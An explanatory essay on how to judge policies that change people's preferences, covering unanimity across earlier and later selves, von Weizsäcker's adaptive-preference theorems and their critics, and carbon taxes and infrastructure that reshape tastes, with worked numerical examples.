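Requiring approval at both dates is a simple form of unanimity, under which the council prefers one option to another only if every relevant self does. Each self only has to rank the options, so the council needs no weights or common scale, and doubling the later scores would not change the result. The rule is therefore attractive where a common scale is hard to defend, and some researchers have proposed a version of it for AI systems that influence their users.

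In the invented city, the earlier selves prefer the cars and the later selves prefer the ban, so the rule ranks neither option above the other. A council that refused to act without unanimous support would still keep the cars, but only because they were already there. It would also keep a ban if it had inherited one.

The council still has to decide which selves are relevant. If the cars stay, nobody will adapt to a car-free centre, so all the selves who exist will prefer the cars. They would no longer be unanimous if the council also consulted the selves who would exist under a ban.

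Agreement can also depend on conflicting beliefs. Pettigrew describes two friends, Maura and Noni, deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*. It could be a biography of the president, which would give Maura a utility of 3 and Noni a utility of −5, or a political drama, for which their utilities are reversed. Maura is 75 per cent sure that it's the biography, and Noni is 75 per cent sure that it's the drama. Each expects a utility of 1 from going, compared with 0 from staying at home, so they agree to go. But their average utility will be −1 whichever film is showing, and they would stop agreeing if they found out which one it was. Earlier and later selves could approve of a policy for reasons that conflict in the same way, so the council should ask why they approve before it relies on their agreement.

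The woman in the nudging case has no false beliefs, and she and her later self both rank parenthood first. But she will value her life much less if she chooses parenthood, and the council cannot learn this from the two rankings. To detect it, the council has to compare how strongly she values her life at different dates, which requires the common scale that unanimity was supposed to make unnecessary.

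Unanimity is even harder to reach among many residents. If Stockholm had required everyone's agreement, it could have neither introduced its congestion charge nor later abolished it.

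## Ranking outcomes by sequences of improvements

Von Weizsäcker asks whether a person could get from one outcome to another by steps she prefers when she takes each one. If she could get from $x$ to $y$ this way, but not from $y$ to $x$, he ranks $y$ above $x$. Averaging and unanimity both compare the judgements of a person's different selves, but each step here depends only on the preferences she holds at the time, so he needs no weights and no common scale.

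### Induced preferences and improvement sequences

His model covers a person whose preferences depend only on her own past consumption. An option $x$ is a basket containing a given quantity of each good. If she keeps consuming $x$, her preferences eventually settle into what he calls the preferences induced by $x$, or $\rho(x)$. In the invented city, the cars induce the before-preferences and the ban induces the after-preferences.

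Let $y \succ_q x$ mean that she prefers $y$ to $x$ when her preferences are $q$. In von Weizsäcker's sense, her preferences are adaptive if, for any two baskets,

$$y \succ_{\rho(x)} x \quad \text{implies} \quad y \succ_{\rho(y)} x,$$

and if the same holds when we replace "prefers" with "likes at least as much". For example, if she lives in Berlin and would rather live in Paris, she must still prefer Paris once she has settled there. Berliners and Parisians may also each prefer their own city. Preferences that never change meet the condition too, so the standard theory is a special case of his. Elster's fox, who wants less because less is available, is another.

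An improvement sequence is a list of baskets $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T$ in which she prefers each basket to the one before it, judging by the preferences that the earlier basket induced:

$$x_{k+1} \succ_{\rho(x_k)} x_k.$$

This assumes that she adapts fully to each basket before she takes the next step, a simplification that von Weizsäcker calls the classroom model.

### Why some tastes lead in circles

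Suppose a woman always wants whichever of two things she lacks. When she has $x$ she prefers $y$, and once she is used to $y$ she prefers $x$. Then $x, y, x$ is an improvement sequence that returns her to where she started after two improvements. Von Weizsäcker imagines a man like this who would sell his piano for €500 but, once without it, would pay €700 for a similar one. After both trades he has a piano again but is €200 poorer. If somebody then gives him €200, he is back where he began, although he welcomed every step. Self-undermining changes have the same structure. Bykvist gives the example of a woman who wants to be married while she is single and wants to be single once she is married.

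Adaptive preferences rule out this two-step circle. If she moves from $x$ to $y$, she prefers $y$ to $x$ while she is used to $x$. By definition, she still prefers $y$ to $x$ once she is used to $y$, so she won't move back.

With three options, however, she can still go in a circle:

| She is used to | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A | B, A, C |
| B | C, B, A |
| C | A, C, B |

These preferences are adaptive. For instance, she prefers B to A both when she is used to A and when she is used to B. Yet she moves from A to B, B to C, and C back to A, so von Weizsäcker needs further assumptions.

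### The two theorems

He makes three, all about baskets of goods that come in any quantity:

- **Continuity.** If she prefers one basket to another, slight changes in the baskets or in her preferences don't reverse this.
- **Non-satiation.** She prefers a basket with more of every good, whatever her current preferences.
- **Regularity.** An indifference curve joins baskets that she likes equally. If two curves from different preferences pass through the same basket, they either coincide or meet nowhere else. With more than two goods, he also assumes that she can avoid detours: if $x, y, z$ is an improvement sequence, some mixture of $x$ and $z$ could replace $y$ as the middle step.

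By Theorem 1, if preferences are adaptive and meet these assumptions, no improvement sequence returns to its starting point.

Theorem 2 starts from the absence of circles. Suppose that preferences are continuous and non-satiated, that no improvement sequence is circular, and that what a person ends up buying on a constant budget doesn't depend on the tastes she started with. Then there is a fixed function $V$ such that

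$$V(y) > V(x) \quad \text{exactly when an improvement sequence leads from } x \text{ to } y.$$

It follows that her preferences are adaptive. Although $V$ looks like an ordinary utility function, it represents which baskets she could reach by improving steps, not how much she likes them at any date. It stays the same while her preferences change.

Von Weizsäcker gives a short argument for why circles disappear, for readers willing to compare scores across different preferences. Assume that she scores every basket highest when she is used to it. Then each step raises her score, and getting used to the new basket never lowers it:

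$$U(x_0; \rho(x_0)) < U(x_1; \rho(x_0)) \le U(x_1; \rho(x_1)) < U(x_2; \rho(x_1)) \le \dots$$

She can't return to $x_0$ with a higher score than she had there before. His full proof avoids comparing such scores, but it is much longer and relies on regularity.

### An example with tea and coffee

Von Weizsäcker illustrates the theory with two goods, which we can take to be tea and coffee. Let $z$ be the ratio of tea to coffee that a woman buys, $w$ the ratio she is used to, and $p$ the price of tea divided by the price of coffee. She buys

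$$z = b\,w^{\mu}\,p^{-1/\gamma},$$

where $b$ is a constant, $\mu$ is the strength of habit (from 0 up to, but not including, 1), and a lower $\gamma$ means that she switches more readily between the drinks. In the long run she is used to what she buys, so $w = z$. Solving for $z$ gives

$$z = b^{1/(1-\mu)}\,p^{-1/(\gamma(1-\mu))}.$$

He uses $\gamma = 2$ and $\mu = \tfrac12$. If we also set $b = 1$, she buys $z = \sqrt{w/p}$ at first and $z = 1/p$ in the long run. Suppose she is used to equal amounts and the price of tea falls to a quarter of the price of coffee. She first buys twice as much tea as coffee. As she drinks more tea she acquires a taste for it, and she eventually buys four times as much tea as coffee.

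The following score for $x_1$ cups of tea and $x_2$ cups of coffee fits these purchases:

$$U(x_1, x_2; w) = -\left(\frac{w}{x_1} + \frac{1}{x_2}\right).$$

We can use it to compare ten cups of each a week with 40 cups of tea and five of coffee.

| | 10 tea, 10 coffee | 40 tea, 5 coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Used to 10 and 10 ($w = 1$) | −0.200 | −0.225 |
| Used to 40 and 5 ($w = 8$) | −0.900 | −0.400 |

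She prefers whichever basket she is used to, just as the city's residents do. But suppose somebody offers her 20 cups of tea and seven of coffee. When she is used to ten of each, she scores this offer at −0.193, higher than the basket she has, so she accepts. Once she is used to the new basket, she scores it at −0.286 and the basket of 40 cups of tea and five of coffee at −0.271, so she switches again. An improvement sequence therefore leads from 10 and 10 to 40 and 5.

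No sequence of improvements leads from the second basket back to the first. If a step multiplies her tea by $a$ and her coffee by $c$, she prefers the result exactly when $1/a + 1/c < 2$, which requires $ac > 1$. Every improving step therefore raises the product of the two quantities, so we can use $V = x_1 x_2$, which is 100 for the first basket and 200 for the second.

A shopper who maximised this $V$ would spend half her budget on each drink and so buy them in the ratio $1/p$, as this woman does in the long run. An economist could therefore estimate $V$ from what people buy after prices have been stable for some time. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, concludes that cost-benefit analysts can keep measuring consumers' gains from demand curves, provided they use long-run ones.

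### Pollak's counterexample

Von Weizsäcker proved a result of this kind for two goods in 1971. He also made a conjecture about the existence of a long-run utility function, a fixed function that accounts for people's purchases after their habits have settled. Robert Pollak's *Habit formation and long-run utility functions* (1976) gave a counterexample. Pollak studied consumers whose habits depend linearly on past purchases and whose spending on each good rises linearly with income. He showed that they have a long-run utility function only if their short-run utility is additive, meaning it is a sum of separate contributions from each good. Additivity is restrictive because it doesn't allow the benefit of sugar to depend on how much tea a person has.

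Von Weizsäcker recalls that many theorists believed his result would not extend beyond two goods, and that nobody took up the idea. His later theorems extend it by adding conditions. They don't overturn Pollak's counterexample, because at least one of the conditions must fail wherever no fixed function exists. In 2005 he assumed that improvement paths are not circular and derived people's resistance to change from that assumption. By 2013 he was starting from adaptive preferences, and needed the assumption about detours to rule out circular paths when there are three or more goods. Munro and Sugden had published a related theorem in 2003.

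People also often take the next step before they have fully adapted to the last one. In 2013 von Weizsäcker had not managed to show that the classroom assumptions exclude circles when preferences change continuously, but he could show it if he also assumed that preferences are "smoothly" adaptive, meaning roughly that a person never likes a basket less while she is getting used to it. He keeps this version of the theorem in his 2024 book, *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences*. An economist who wants to use $V$ therefore has to check both whether people have habits and how habits in different goods interact.

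### From reachable to better

Von Weizsäcker adds the Improvement Axiom to get from the claim that a person could reach an outcome by steps she prefers to the claim that the outcome is better for her. Under this axiom, people prefer an improvement sequence to staying where they are for good, provided they expect that the sequence won't take them back to the start. He considers this a weak assumption, because people in everyday life want improvements even though they know that their wants will change. The axiom is the only place where he compares different preferences. He avoids relying on a larger set of meta-preferences because economists who do so usually assume that those are fixed, which brings back the assumption of fixed preferences that he set out to remove.

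The economist Christoph Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, objects that the axiom introduces a new kind of preference. Elsewhere in the theory, a person compares baskets at a single moment, but here she compares whole sequences. If she can do that, it is unclear why economists should still want a ranking of baskets. Her preference between sequences might also change with experience, as when residents choosing between thirty-year histories answer differently at t and t+1.

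He also points out that von Weizsäcker implicitly infers from a person's preference for a sequence that its end is better than its beginning, even if she would refuse to go there directly. A government that took $V$ to represent her true interests could then force her to go straight to the end, as a parent forces a child to practise the piano. But the axiom supports at most the gradual route. If somebody moved the tea drinker straight from ten cups of each to 40 and five, she would be worse off by her own preferences until she adapted.

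A person may object to a sequence of improvements even if it is gradual and she makes no mistake about it. For example, a council could close one street a year, and a resident might welcome each closure because it makes her own street quieter. But if she believes people should be free to drive where they like, and sees where the closures are leading, she may refuse the first one.

### Back to the city centre

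Residents of the invented city have adaptive preferences, since they prefer whichever centre they live with. Introducing the ban would take them from 10 to 6 by the preferences they hold at the time, and repealing it would take them from 8 to 5. With only these two options, there is no improvement sequence in either direction, so the method can't rank them. Theorem 2 doesn't cover a choice between all cars and none, because it applies to goods that come in any quantity.

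The council could add an intermediate step by closing half the streets. The table keeps the four original scores and adds invented ones.

| Residents are used to | Cars stay | Half closed | Car-free centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| Half closed | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Car-free centre | 5 | 7 | 8 |

Residents now accept the half-closure, get used to it, and then accept the full ban. They wouldn't take either step back, so the method ranks the ban above the cars. With other scores for the new option, the sequence could run the opposite way. Suppose people used to either the ban or the cars scored the half-closure at 9, while people used to the half-closure scored the cars at 9, the half-closure at 8 and the ban at 6. Residents would then move from the ban to the half-closure, then to the cars, and stay there. The original table fits both cases. To tell them apart, the council would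 have to forecast the preferences of people used to an arrangement the city has never had.

Compensating residents also makes some direct steps acceptable. In the earlier cost-benefit example, the average resident would pay $40 a year to keep the cars and, once she has adapted to the ban, $30 a year to keep them out. If she would accept the same amounts as compensation, the ban plus $41 a year ranks above the cars, and the cars plus $31 a year rank above the ban. These rankings don't determine whether the ban or the cars rank higher without compensation.

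A temporary payment can allow more outcomes to be ranked. Suppose residents would reject the half-closure alone but accept it with $20 a year. Once they are used to the half-closure, they might prefer a full ban without the money to a half-closure with it. Von Weizsäcker describes a consumer who similarly borrows to spend more than her budget while her tastes change. She reaches a basket that she now prefers and that costs less, and repays the loan from what she saves.

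### How often are preferences adaptive?

Von Weizsäcker believes that preferences are generally adaptive. If they are, consuming more of something today should raise demand for it later, and he cites a large body of research that finds such habits, as well as experiments in which people value a coffee mug more once they own it. He also argues that people with anti-adaptive preferences would lose money to traders, like the man with the piano, so they would learn better or, over many generations, die out. Christoph Vanberg agrees that adaptive preferences capture much of human psychology, but criticises a related argument, that preferences are adaptive because behaviour would be completely unpredictable if they were anti-adaptive. People might follow neither pattern and still be fairly predictable.

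Some of the evidence may not concern preferences. Von Weizsäcker counts a reluctance to switch as adaptive even if it comes from moving costs, durable goods such as vacuum cleaners, or better knowledge of familiar products. He can do so because he thinks a free choice deserves respect whatever caused it. But a tenant who stays in her flat only because removal vans are expensive has not come to like it more, and she would move if the council paid for the van.

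Boredom is a more direct challenge, because someone who has eaten meat for several days may want fish, and after several days of fish she may want meat again. Von Weizsäcker replies that economists should measure consumption over periods long enough to include the whole cycle. Over a month, she may have a stable taste for a mixture of the two. People who grow up eating a lot of meat also tend to keep eating it.

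This works well for meals, but less well for a man who takes up a new hobby every few years and eventually returns to an old one, because a period that covers his cycle might last most of his adult life. If economists can lengthen the period whenever they find a circle, no circle can count against the hypothesis, so they need to fix the period before they look at the data. Even then, some experiences, such as persistent noise, seem to grow more unpleasant with time.

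Addiction causes the opposite problem, because it fits the definition of adaptive preferences well. The more a person smokes, the more she prefers smoking to not smoking. Vanberg objects here to the Improvement Axiom, arguing that few people would choose to start a sequence that makes them dependent on alcohol or tobacco, even if they would want the next drink or cigarette at each step.

Von Weizsäcker suggests that a smoker may be stuck in an inferior position because she lacks the willpower to follow an improvement path out of it without help. This can't be true of every smoker. If a smoker took up smoking through steps she preferred at the time, and nothing else in her life changed, then by Theorem 1 no improvement sequence leads back to not smoking, and $V$ ranks smoking higher. His suggestion fits better if something other than her own preferred steps led her to smoke, such as cigarette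 advertising, which he mentions as a possible cause.

### Starting points and other people

Theorem 2 assumes that people with the same budget eventually buy the same things, wherever they start. Von Weizsäcker accepts that this assumption often fails. A person may settle at a basket from which no small change looks attractive, although a long sequence of improvements would take her to a better one. He thinks countries can be stuck in the same way. The British, the Germans and the Swiss each prefer their own way of paying for health care, and he supposes that $V$ gives the three systems different ranks. If so, two of the countries could improve by switching, but he thinks no such switch is politically feasible.

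He derives a test for advertising from this: it may be illegitimate if it keeps consumers at an inferior basket when they would otherwise have settled at a better one. He doesn't object to persuasion as such, since he sees no reason to treat tastes before an advertisement as true and tastes after it as distorted. A regulator would need to know $V$ to apply the test, and she couldn't simply infer it from long-run purchases, because these now depend on where people started.

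The theorems also leave out the influence of other people. If neighbours imitate one another, a fall in the price of bicycles raises demand more in the long run than at first, as it does when people form habits. Von Weizsäcker therefore treats imitation as a form of adaptive preferences. People who want to be different have the opposite effect, since they abandon a style once it spreads. Imitation also means that a woman's preferences can change because her neighbour bought a bicycle, even if she has taken no step herself. Her neighbour's sequence of improvements may then leave her worse off.

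In *The Normative Co-evolution of the Market Economy and Democracy* (2017), von Weizsäcker argues that such influences are legitimate if they compete with one another and nobody has a monopoly of influence. Economists can then accept the resulting preferences as a measure of people's welfare, and the state doesn't have to judge the quality of each influence. But competition can also leave people with more options and messages than they can think about, so that they fall back on a default or whatever catches their eye. They may then feel that the choice was hardly their own.

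### Judging procedures instead of outcomes

The economist Viktor Vanberg would drop the ranking. He distinguishes utility individualism, which judges policies by how well they serve people's interests, from choice individualism, which requires that people themselves be allowed to choose. Under choice individualism, an economist compares the rules under which people trade and vote, and asks whether those people would voluntarily agree to them. This approach still works when preferences change, because people can only choose by the preferences they have at the time. Christoph Vanberg notes that it doesn't require preferences to be adaptive. It also fits von Weizsäcker's own comparison of preferences to votes.

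In the invented city, the council would put the ban to a vote under rules that residents accept. Residents would vote to keep the cars, or to keep the ban if an earlier council had already imposed it. Von Weizsäcker sees this as a weakness of majority voting, because people with adaptive preferences will usually vote for what they have. He relies on entrepreneurs to try things that a majority would have rejected. An entrepreneur can win customers for a new telephone one at a time, but can't test the ban this way, because a city centre can't be closed to traffic only for those who want it closed.

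Viktor Vanberg requires choices to be voluntary and informed, and sees providing information as the way to help people whose preferences may change. A 2013 study by Scott Halpern, George Loewenstein and colleagues suggests that information may not be enough. They asked patients with terminal illnesses to choose between comfort care and treatment to extend life, on randomly assigned forms. When comfort care was already ticked, 77 per cent chose it, compared with 61 per cent when neither box was ticked and 43 per cent when life extension was ticked. The researchers then explained the random assignment and let the patients change their answers, but only two of 132 did.

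All three groups chose freely and, by the end, knew how the form might have influenced them. Some patients may have had no strong preference at first, and so could sincerely endorse either answer. An economist who accepts every informed choice has to accept opposite answers from similar people, even when the answers differ because of a box on the form.

One response is to help people examine their preferences, for example by teaching them simple rules for comparing options, without deciding for them what they should want. Amartya Sen argues that freedom includes the power to question prevailing norms and values as well as to choose among options. People who have practised examining their preferences may rely less on defaults and on the most forceful speakers. But the residents of the invented city could still reflect carefully at t and choose the cars, then reflect again at t+1 and choose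 the ban.

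## Finding a fixed standard for large policies, with climate policy as the case

To cut greenhouse gas emissions to net zero, governments have to change how people travel, eat and heat their homes, and keep the new policies in force for decades. Over that time, the policies are likely to change what people want. Economists who estimate the cost of cutting emissions mostly ignore this and use present preferences to value what people give up, such as beef or a drive to work. In 2016, Mattauch and Hepburn knew of no integrated assessment model (a large model that combines the economy with the climate) in which climate policy changed preferences. *Endogenous preference for non-market goods in carbon abatement decision* (2023) names only two exceptions in the wider literature on managing the climate.

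Suppose a man would now pay €5 more for a beef dinner than for lentils, but after some years of a meat tax would pay only €1 more. If he gives up 100 beef dinners a year, he loses €500 a year by his original preferences and €100 by his later ones. Mattauch and Hepburn conclude that models that assume fixed tastes overstate the cost of cutting emissions, so the cuts they imply are too small. This follows only if the later preferences are the right ones for measuring the loss. To defend the lower figure, an economist needs a standard that stays the same while tastes change.

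### A carbon tax that changes tastes

Mattauch, Hepburn and colleagues (2022), in *The economics of climate change with endogenous preferences*, study a consumer who chooses between a clean good and a dirty one. Her utility is

$$U = \left[(\alpha C)^{\gamma} + ((1-\alpha)D)^{\gamma}\right]^{1/\gamma}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1,$$

where $C$ and $D$ are the quantities she buys and a higher $\gamma$ means that she switches between them more readily. The parameter $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. They call it her appreciation of the clean good, and the higher it is, the more of that good she buys at given prices.

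The government adds a tax $\tau$ to the price of the dirty good. In the standard model, this only makes the dirty good more expensive. Here it also changes her appreciation from $\alpha$ to $\alpha + \beta\tau$. If $\beta$ is positive, the tax strengthens her taste for clean goods, which economists call crowding in. They call it crowding out when $\beta$ is negative and the tax weakens that taste, perhaps because she feels she has done her duty by paying.

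Suppose both goods cost 1 before tax and $\gamma$ is one half. She then buys clean and dirty goods in the ratio

$$\frac{C}{D} = \frac{\alpha + \beta\tau}{1 - (\alpha + \beta\tau)}\,(1+\tau)^2.$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, a value Mattauch and colleagues use in a simulation, she buys three clean units for every seven dirty ones when there is no tax. The tax the government needs to get her to buy equal amounts depends heavily on $\beta$. The table uses invented values for $\beta$.

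| Effect of the tax on her tastes | $\beta$ | Tax needed, as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding in | 0.1 | 39% |
| None | 0 | 53% |
| Crowding out | −0.1 | 100% |
| Stronger crowding out | −0.2 | No tax is high enough |

In the last row, she never buys more than about 0.56 clean units for each dirty one. Once the tax passes roughly 55 per cent, raising it further puts her off clean goods more than the higher price puts her off dirty ones. Mattauch and colleagues prove that, in general, when goods can replace each other, the government needs a higher tax than usual to reach a given target if there is crowding out and a lower one if there is crowding in.

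The studies they review find effects in both directions. Bruno Lanz and colleagues found that a carbon price of £19 a tonne on food weakened shoppers' own motivation so much that the price would have to rise by as much as £48 to compensate. A tax on plastic bags in Ireland seems to have strengthened people's environmental values. In British Columbia and Sweden, people responded more to a carbon tax than to an equal rise in the price of petrol. Crowding in would produce this difference, but drivers may also have responded more because they expected the tax to last longer than an ordinary price rise, which would not require a change in their preferences.

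People may also pick up tastes from one another. Konc, Mattauch and Stern (2022), in *For climate economics, preferences can and should be treated as endogenous*, describe a model in which a tax leads some people to buy fewer high-carbon goods, and their friends then want fewer too. In their simulations, this influence made a carbon tax 38 per cent more effective. They calibrated the model to data but did not measure the effect of an actual tax. In 2016, Mattauch and Hepburn doubted that carbon prices crowd motivation in or out very strongly, and thought streets and buildings had a clearer effect on preferences.

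The effect of a change in tastes depends on the form of the policy. If a tax strengthens people's motivation to protect the environment, the price of emitting stays the same and emissions fall further than planned. Under a trading scheme, the government fixes total emissions and lets firms trade permits, so the same change in motivation lowers the permit price and leaves emissions unchanged.

None of these calculations requires a standpoint, because the government has already chosen its target and only has to forecast what people will buy. The tax it needs doesn't depend on whether people are better off with their new tastes.

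### Building for the tastes of the next generation

Mattauch and colleagues apply the model to transport by adding a second generation. The first pays for low-carbon infrastructure, such as railways and cycle paths, and the second grows up with it. The investment makes clean travel cheaper for the second generation and also leads that generation to value each clean journey more, so the first generation should build more than it would if tastes were fixed.

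This argument counts the tastes that the investment will produce. Building motorways could produce a similar benefit if people who grew up with them came to love driving. The argument therefore favours railways over motorways only because cars do more damage to the climate and to health.

These other benefits could be large. Mattauch and colleagues cite an estimate by Marco Springmann and colleagues that if people everywhere moved towards the more plant-based diets in standard dietary guidelines, food-related emissions would be 29 to 70 per cent lower by 2050 and global mortality 6 to 10 per cent lower. James Woodcock and colleagues modelled a future in which people in London and Delhi walked slightly further and cycled twice as far. In both cities, the exercise improved people's health more than the cleaner air did. These estimates assume that people change their habits. They don't show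 how far any tax or cycle path would lead people to do so, or whether those who did would also have changed their preferences.

Emissions are sometimes no help in choosing between policies. Mattauch and Hepburn imagine a planner designing a new urban district, who can build it around electric cars or around public transport, walking and cycling. If renewable energy powers both designs, they are equally good for the climate, but they differ greatly in privacy, comfort, exercise and contact with neighbours. Residents will also learn to want different things from a journey depending on which design she builds, so she can't simply ask which one better satisfies their preferences.

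### How to compare people with different tastes

A government that has not fixed a target for emissions has to weigh the damage they do against what people give up to avoid it. In standard theory, it sets the tax equal to $\xi$, the damage from one more unit of the dirty good. In the model, that tax is best only if it also moves people's appreciation of clean goods by exactly the right amount, so that

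$$\alpha^* - \alpha = \beta\xi,$$

where $\alpha^*$ is the best level of appreciation. If crowding in falls short of this, Mattauch and colleagues would raise the tax.

To find $\alpha^*$, the government has to compare how well off people are with different tastes. When $\gamma$ is one half, the most utility a consumer can get from an income $w$ is

$$w\left(\frac{\alpha}{p_C} + \frac{1-\alpha}{p_D}\right),$$

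where $p_C$ and $p_D$ are the prices of the clean and dirty goods. Suppose she has €100, the clean good costs €2 and the dirty good €1. She scores 85 if her appreciation of the clean good is 0.3, and only 70 if it is 0.6. As Mattauch and colleagues point out, a consumer in this model can get more utility by valuing whatever is cheaper. By the same reasoning, Elster's fox did well to go off grapes.

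But as in the council's table, the two scores have no common unit, and multiplying the second by 1.5 would put the greener taste ahead. Mattauch and colleagues acknowledge that a change in $\alpha$ toward greener tastes could raise or lower welfare. Someone with greener tastes may think better of herself, or be miserable because she understands how much damage pollution does. They assume that some comparison is possible and mention three ways to make it.

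One way to find a fixed standard is to assume that utility measures how strongly people prefer things, on a scale that applies across different tastes. Another is to ask about meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. For example, a consumer may like herself better when she cares about the environment. But meta-preferences may change too, and Mattauch and Hepburn see no way to find out how people who are not yet born would want others to shape their preferences.

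The last method, which Marc Fleurbaey and Koichi Tadenuma developed, converts each situation into an equivalent income. The economist fixes reference prices and calculates how much money a person would need at those prices to be as well off, by her own preferences, as she is now. Suppose a tax has raised the dirty good's price to €2, the clean good costs €1 and the consumer has €100. Her utility is 65 if her appreciation is 0.3 and 80 if it is 0.6. If the reference price of both goods is €1, her equivalent income is €65 in the first case and €80 in the second.

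Multiplying either utility function by 1.5 would not change these sums, because the economist uses each function only to compare situations judged by the same tastes. This solves the problem of units, but the result now depends on the reference prices. If the economist uses the taxed prices as the reference instead, the person's equivalent income is €100 with either taste, so green tastes no longer give her an advantage.

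### Looking for stable preferences underneath

Many behavioural economists would deny that the observed preferences are the right ones to compare. They would launder them first, to find the stable preferences that they suppose lie underneath. Let $U(x, f)$ be the utility that explains her choice of option $x$ in context $f$, and $V(x)$ the value the option really has for her. This $V$ has nothing to do with von Weizsäcker's function of the same name, which records where a person can get by steps she prefers. The difference between the two functions is her bias:

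$$b(x, f) = U(x, f) - V(x).$$

An economist who knows the bias in each context can subtract it from observed preferences and judge policies by $V$, which doesn't depend on context.

Suppose a woman in a cafeteria scores cake at 7 and fruit at 6 when the cake is at the front of the counter, but cake at 5 and fruit at 8 when the fruit is at the front. If being at the front adds 2 to an item's score, subtracting the 2 leaves cake at 5 and fruit at 6 in both cases, so fruit is better for her. But perhaps her true scores are 7 and 6, and she chooses fruit when it is at the front only because she feels that the management is watching. Then cake is better for her. An economist can't tell from her choices which explanation is right, and so needs a psychological theory of where the bias comes from.

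Han Bleichrodt and colleagues take their fixed standard from prospect theory. They estimate a person's underlying utility for outcomes separately from her tendencies to give losses extra weight and to misjudge probabilities. They then discard those two distortions and use the underlying utility to decide what is best for her.

In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected that preference laundering treats a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. They argued that psychologists have found no separate mechanism that could produce that agent's preferences. The same processes of attention, memory and feeling produce all of a person's choices, including the ones economists call rational. If so, $V$ does not describe anything in her mind, and subtracting a bias from her choices does not uncover what she really wants.

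Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, adds that even if economists could work out what a perfectly rational version of somebody would prefer, satisfying those preferences might not be good for the real person. Her interests may differ from those of her rational version, and the result might leave her indifferent or deeply upset. A perfectly rational person might also choose to suffer harm in another's place, and satisfying that preference would not make her better off.

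With a large policy, it is hard even to say what the bias would be. In the invented city, the context is the street plan that residents have got used to. To find $V$, the council would need to know how residents would rank the two city centres if they had never got used to any streets, but no such residents exist. Nor is being used to cars any more of a distortion than being used to their absence.

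Mattauch and Hepburn consider a version that doesn't rely on subtracting errors. They suppose that people's preferences about particular things, such as cars and trams, are superficial and follow from fundamental preferences for things like comfort, reliability and privacy. This resembles Stigler and Becker's model, in which people use changing goods and skills to pursue unchanging aims. New streets may change how people prefer to travel, but not their wish for a comfortable and reliable journey.

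The planner in the new district could accept this and still not know what to build. Residents want both privacy, which electric cars provide, and company, which they are more likely to find on a tram. To choose, she has to know how much of one they would give up for the other, and nobody has a good method for measuring these fundamental preferences. Mattauch and Hepburn add that even fundamental preferences may change over a century. Their example is attitudes to risk, which could easily differ from one generation to the next.

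### Repairs that work in a cafeteria

Some philosophers and economists have tried to launder preferences without supposing an inner agent. In coherence-based approaches, they compare each preference with the person's other attitudes. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (*Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, 2026) gives the example of Simon, who always picks cake in the cafeteria at work. When he is training for a marathon, he regrets this and says that he prefers fruit. His regret and his wish to run well both fit the preference for fruit better, so an economist using this approach counts that one, without having to claim that it was hidden inside him all along.

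Other approaches favour preferences that rest on a person's lasting values. Suppose a woman values walking more but takes the lift every day. If her employer paints the stairs to look like a piano and she starts climbing them, Mark Fabian and Malte Dold's approach would count this as an improvement, because her behaviour now matches something she already cares about.

Both methods depend on something staying the same. Moving a cake is unlikely to make Simon give up running, but a large policy may change both the preference the economist is checking and the attitudes she wanted to check it against. In Ljubljana, closing the centre to cars could have changed how much residents liked being outdoors and valued a fast journey. A man who wants to drive may also value speed and time to himself. If he later prefers to walk, he may by then care more about fresh air and meeting people. Each preference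 fits the attitudes he has when he holds it, so both would pass a test of coherence.

Tyler DesRoches defends an approach that relies on people's values. He accepts that values can change in the long run, and he recommends his method for cases like the cafeteria. But the size of a policy is only a rough guide to whether it will change people's values. A national ban on a particular refrigerant may not change anyone's values, while one conversation with a teacher may change a pupil's for life. An evaluator could survey people's values repeatedly before and after a policy. If the relevant values turned out to be stable, methods that rely on them would work even for a whole country.

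### Treating a preference as a range

The 2026 article proposes another approach for cases where nothing stays the same. It builds on a framework that Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel published in 2009. They describe each choice by the available options and by "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that may affect what a person chooses but are not part of what she gets. Examples are the order of items on a menu and what she happened to be thinking about.

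The economist first discards choices people make when they are likely to be misinformed. Suppose a man who prefers apples watches someone put an apple in one closed box and a kiwi in another. If somebody secretly swaps the fruit before he picks the box he thinks holds the apple, his choice is not evidence of which fruit is better for him. If a person's choices still vary after such cases are removed, Bernheim and Rangel do not look for a true preference among them. They rank one option above another only as far as the remaining choices allow.

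Simon, for instance, owns tickets for standing places at a football match. He would sell them for €20 when thinking about his career and for €30 when thinking about how much he would enjoy the game. When he wrongly believes they are for seats, he wants €100. The economist discards the last figure and concludes that keeping the tickets is worth between €20 and €30 to him.

On the 2026 article's preferred reading, Simon has no exact valuation, and his preference is the range itself. One could instead read the range as an estimate of an exact valuation, but the range might then not contain it, because both prices could be too low for the same reason. Some decision theorists also describe beliefs as ranges. For example, a graduate whose adviser thinks her chance of an academic job is between 3 and 10 per cent would have no reason to believe that it is exactly 3.5 per cent.

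The article applies this to a government that is deciding whether to allow only the sale of an energy-efficient appliance. Future savings are uncertain, so a buyer has an even chance of gaining €1,500 or losing €1,000 compared with buying the ordinary model. If she counts gains and losses equally, the efficient model is worth

$$0.5 \times 1{,}500 - 0.5 \times 1{,}000 = 250 \text{ euros}$$

more to her than the ordinary one. If she counts losses double, it is worth

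$$0.5 \times 1{,}500 - 2 \times 0.5 \times 1{,}000 = -250 \text{ euros}.$$

Suppose she counts losses double while the ordinary model is still on sale, because the gamble then seems like a departure from what she has. Once everyone has to buy the efficient model, the gamble becomes normal and she counts gains and losses equally. The rule would be bad for her by the preferences she had before it and good by the ones she has after it, even though she learns nothing new about the appliance. Bleichrodt and colleagues would treat the double weight as a bias and recommend the rule. On the range view, the rule is worth somewhere between −€250 and €250 to her, and her preferences alone don't show whether it is good or bad.

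The article proposes that the economist use other evidence as well to decide. This makes sense on Hausman and McPherson's view that preferences are evidence of what is good for people rather than what makes it good. The article supports this view with the philosopher Richard Kraut's argument that if someone wants a thing for good reasons, those reasons make it good for her, and it would still be good for her if a miracle removed her desire for it. An economist can therefore combine what people want with, for example, a randomised trial that measures how the appliance affects their lives.

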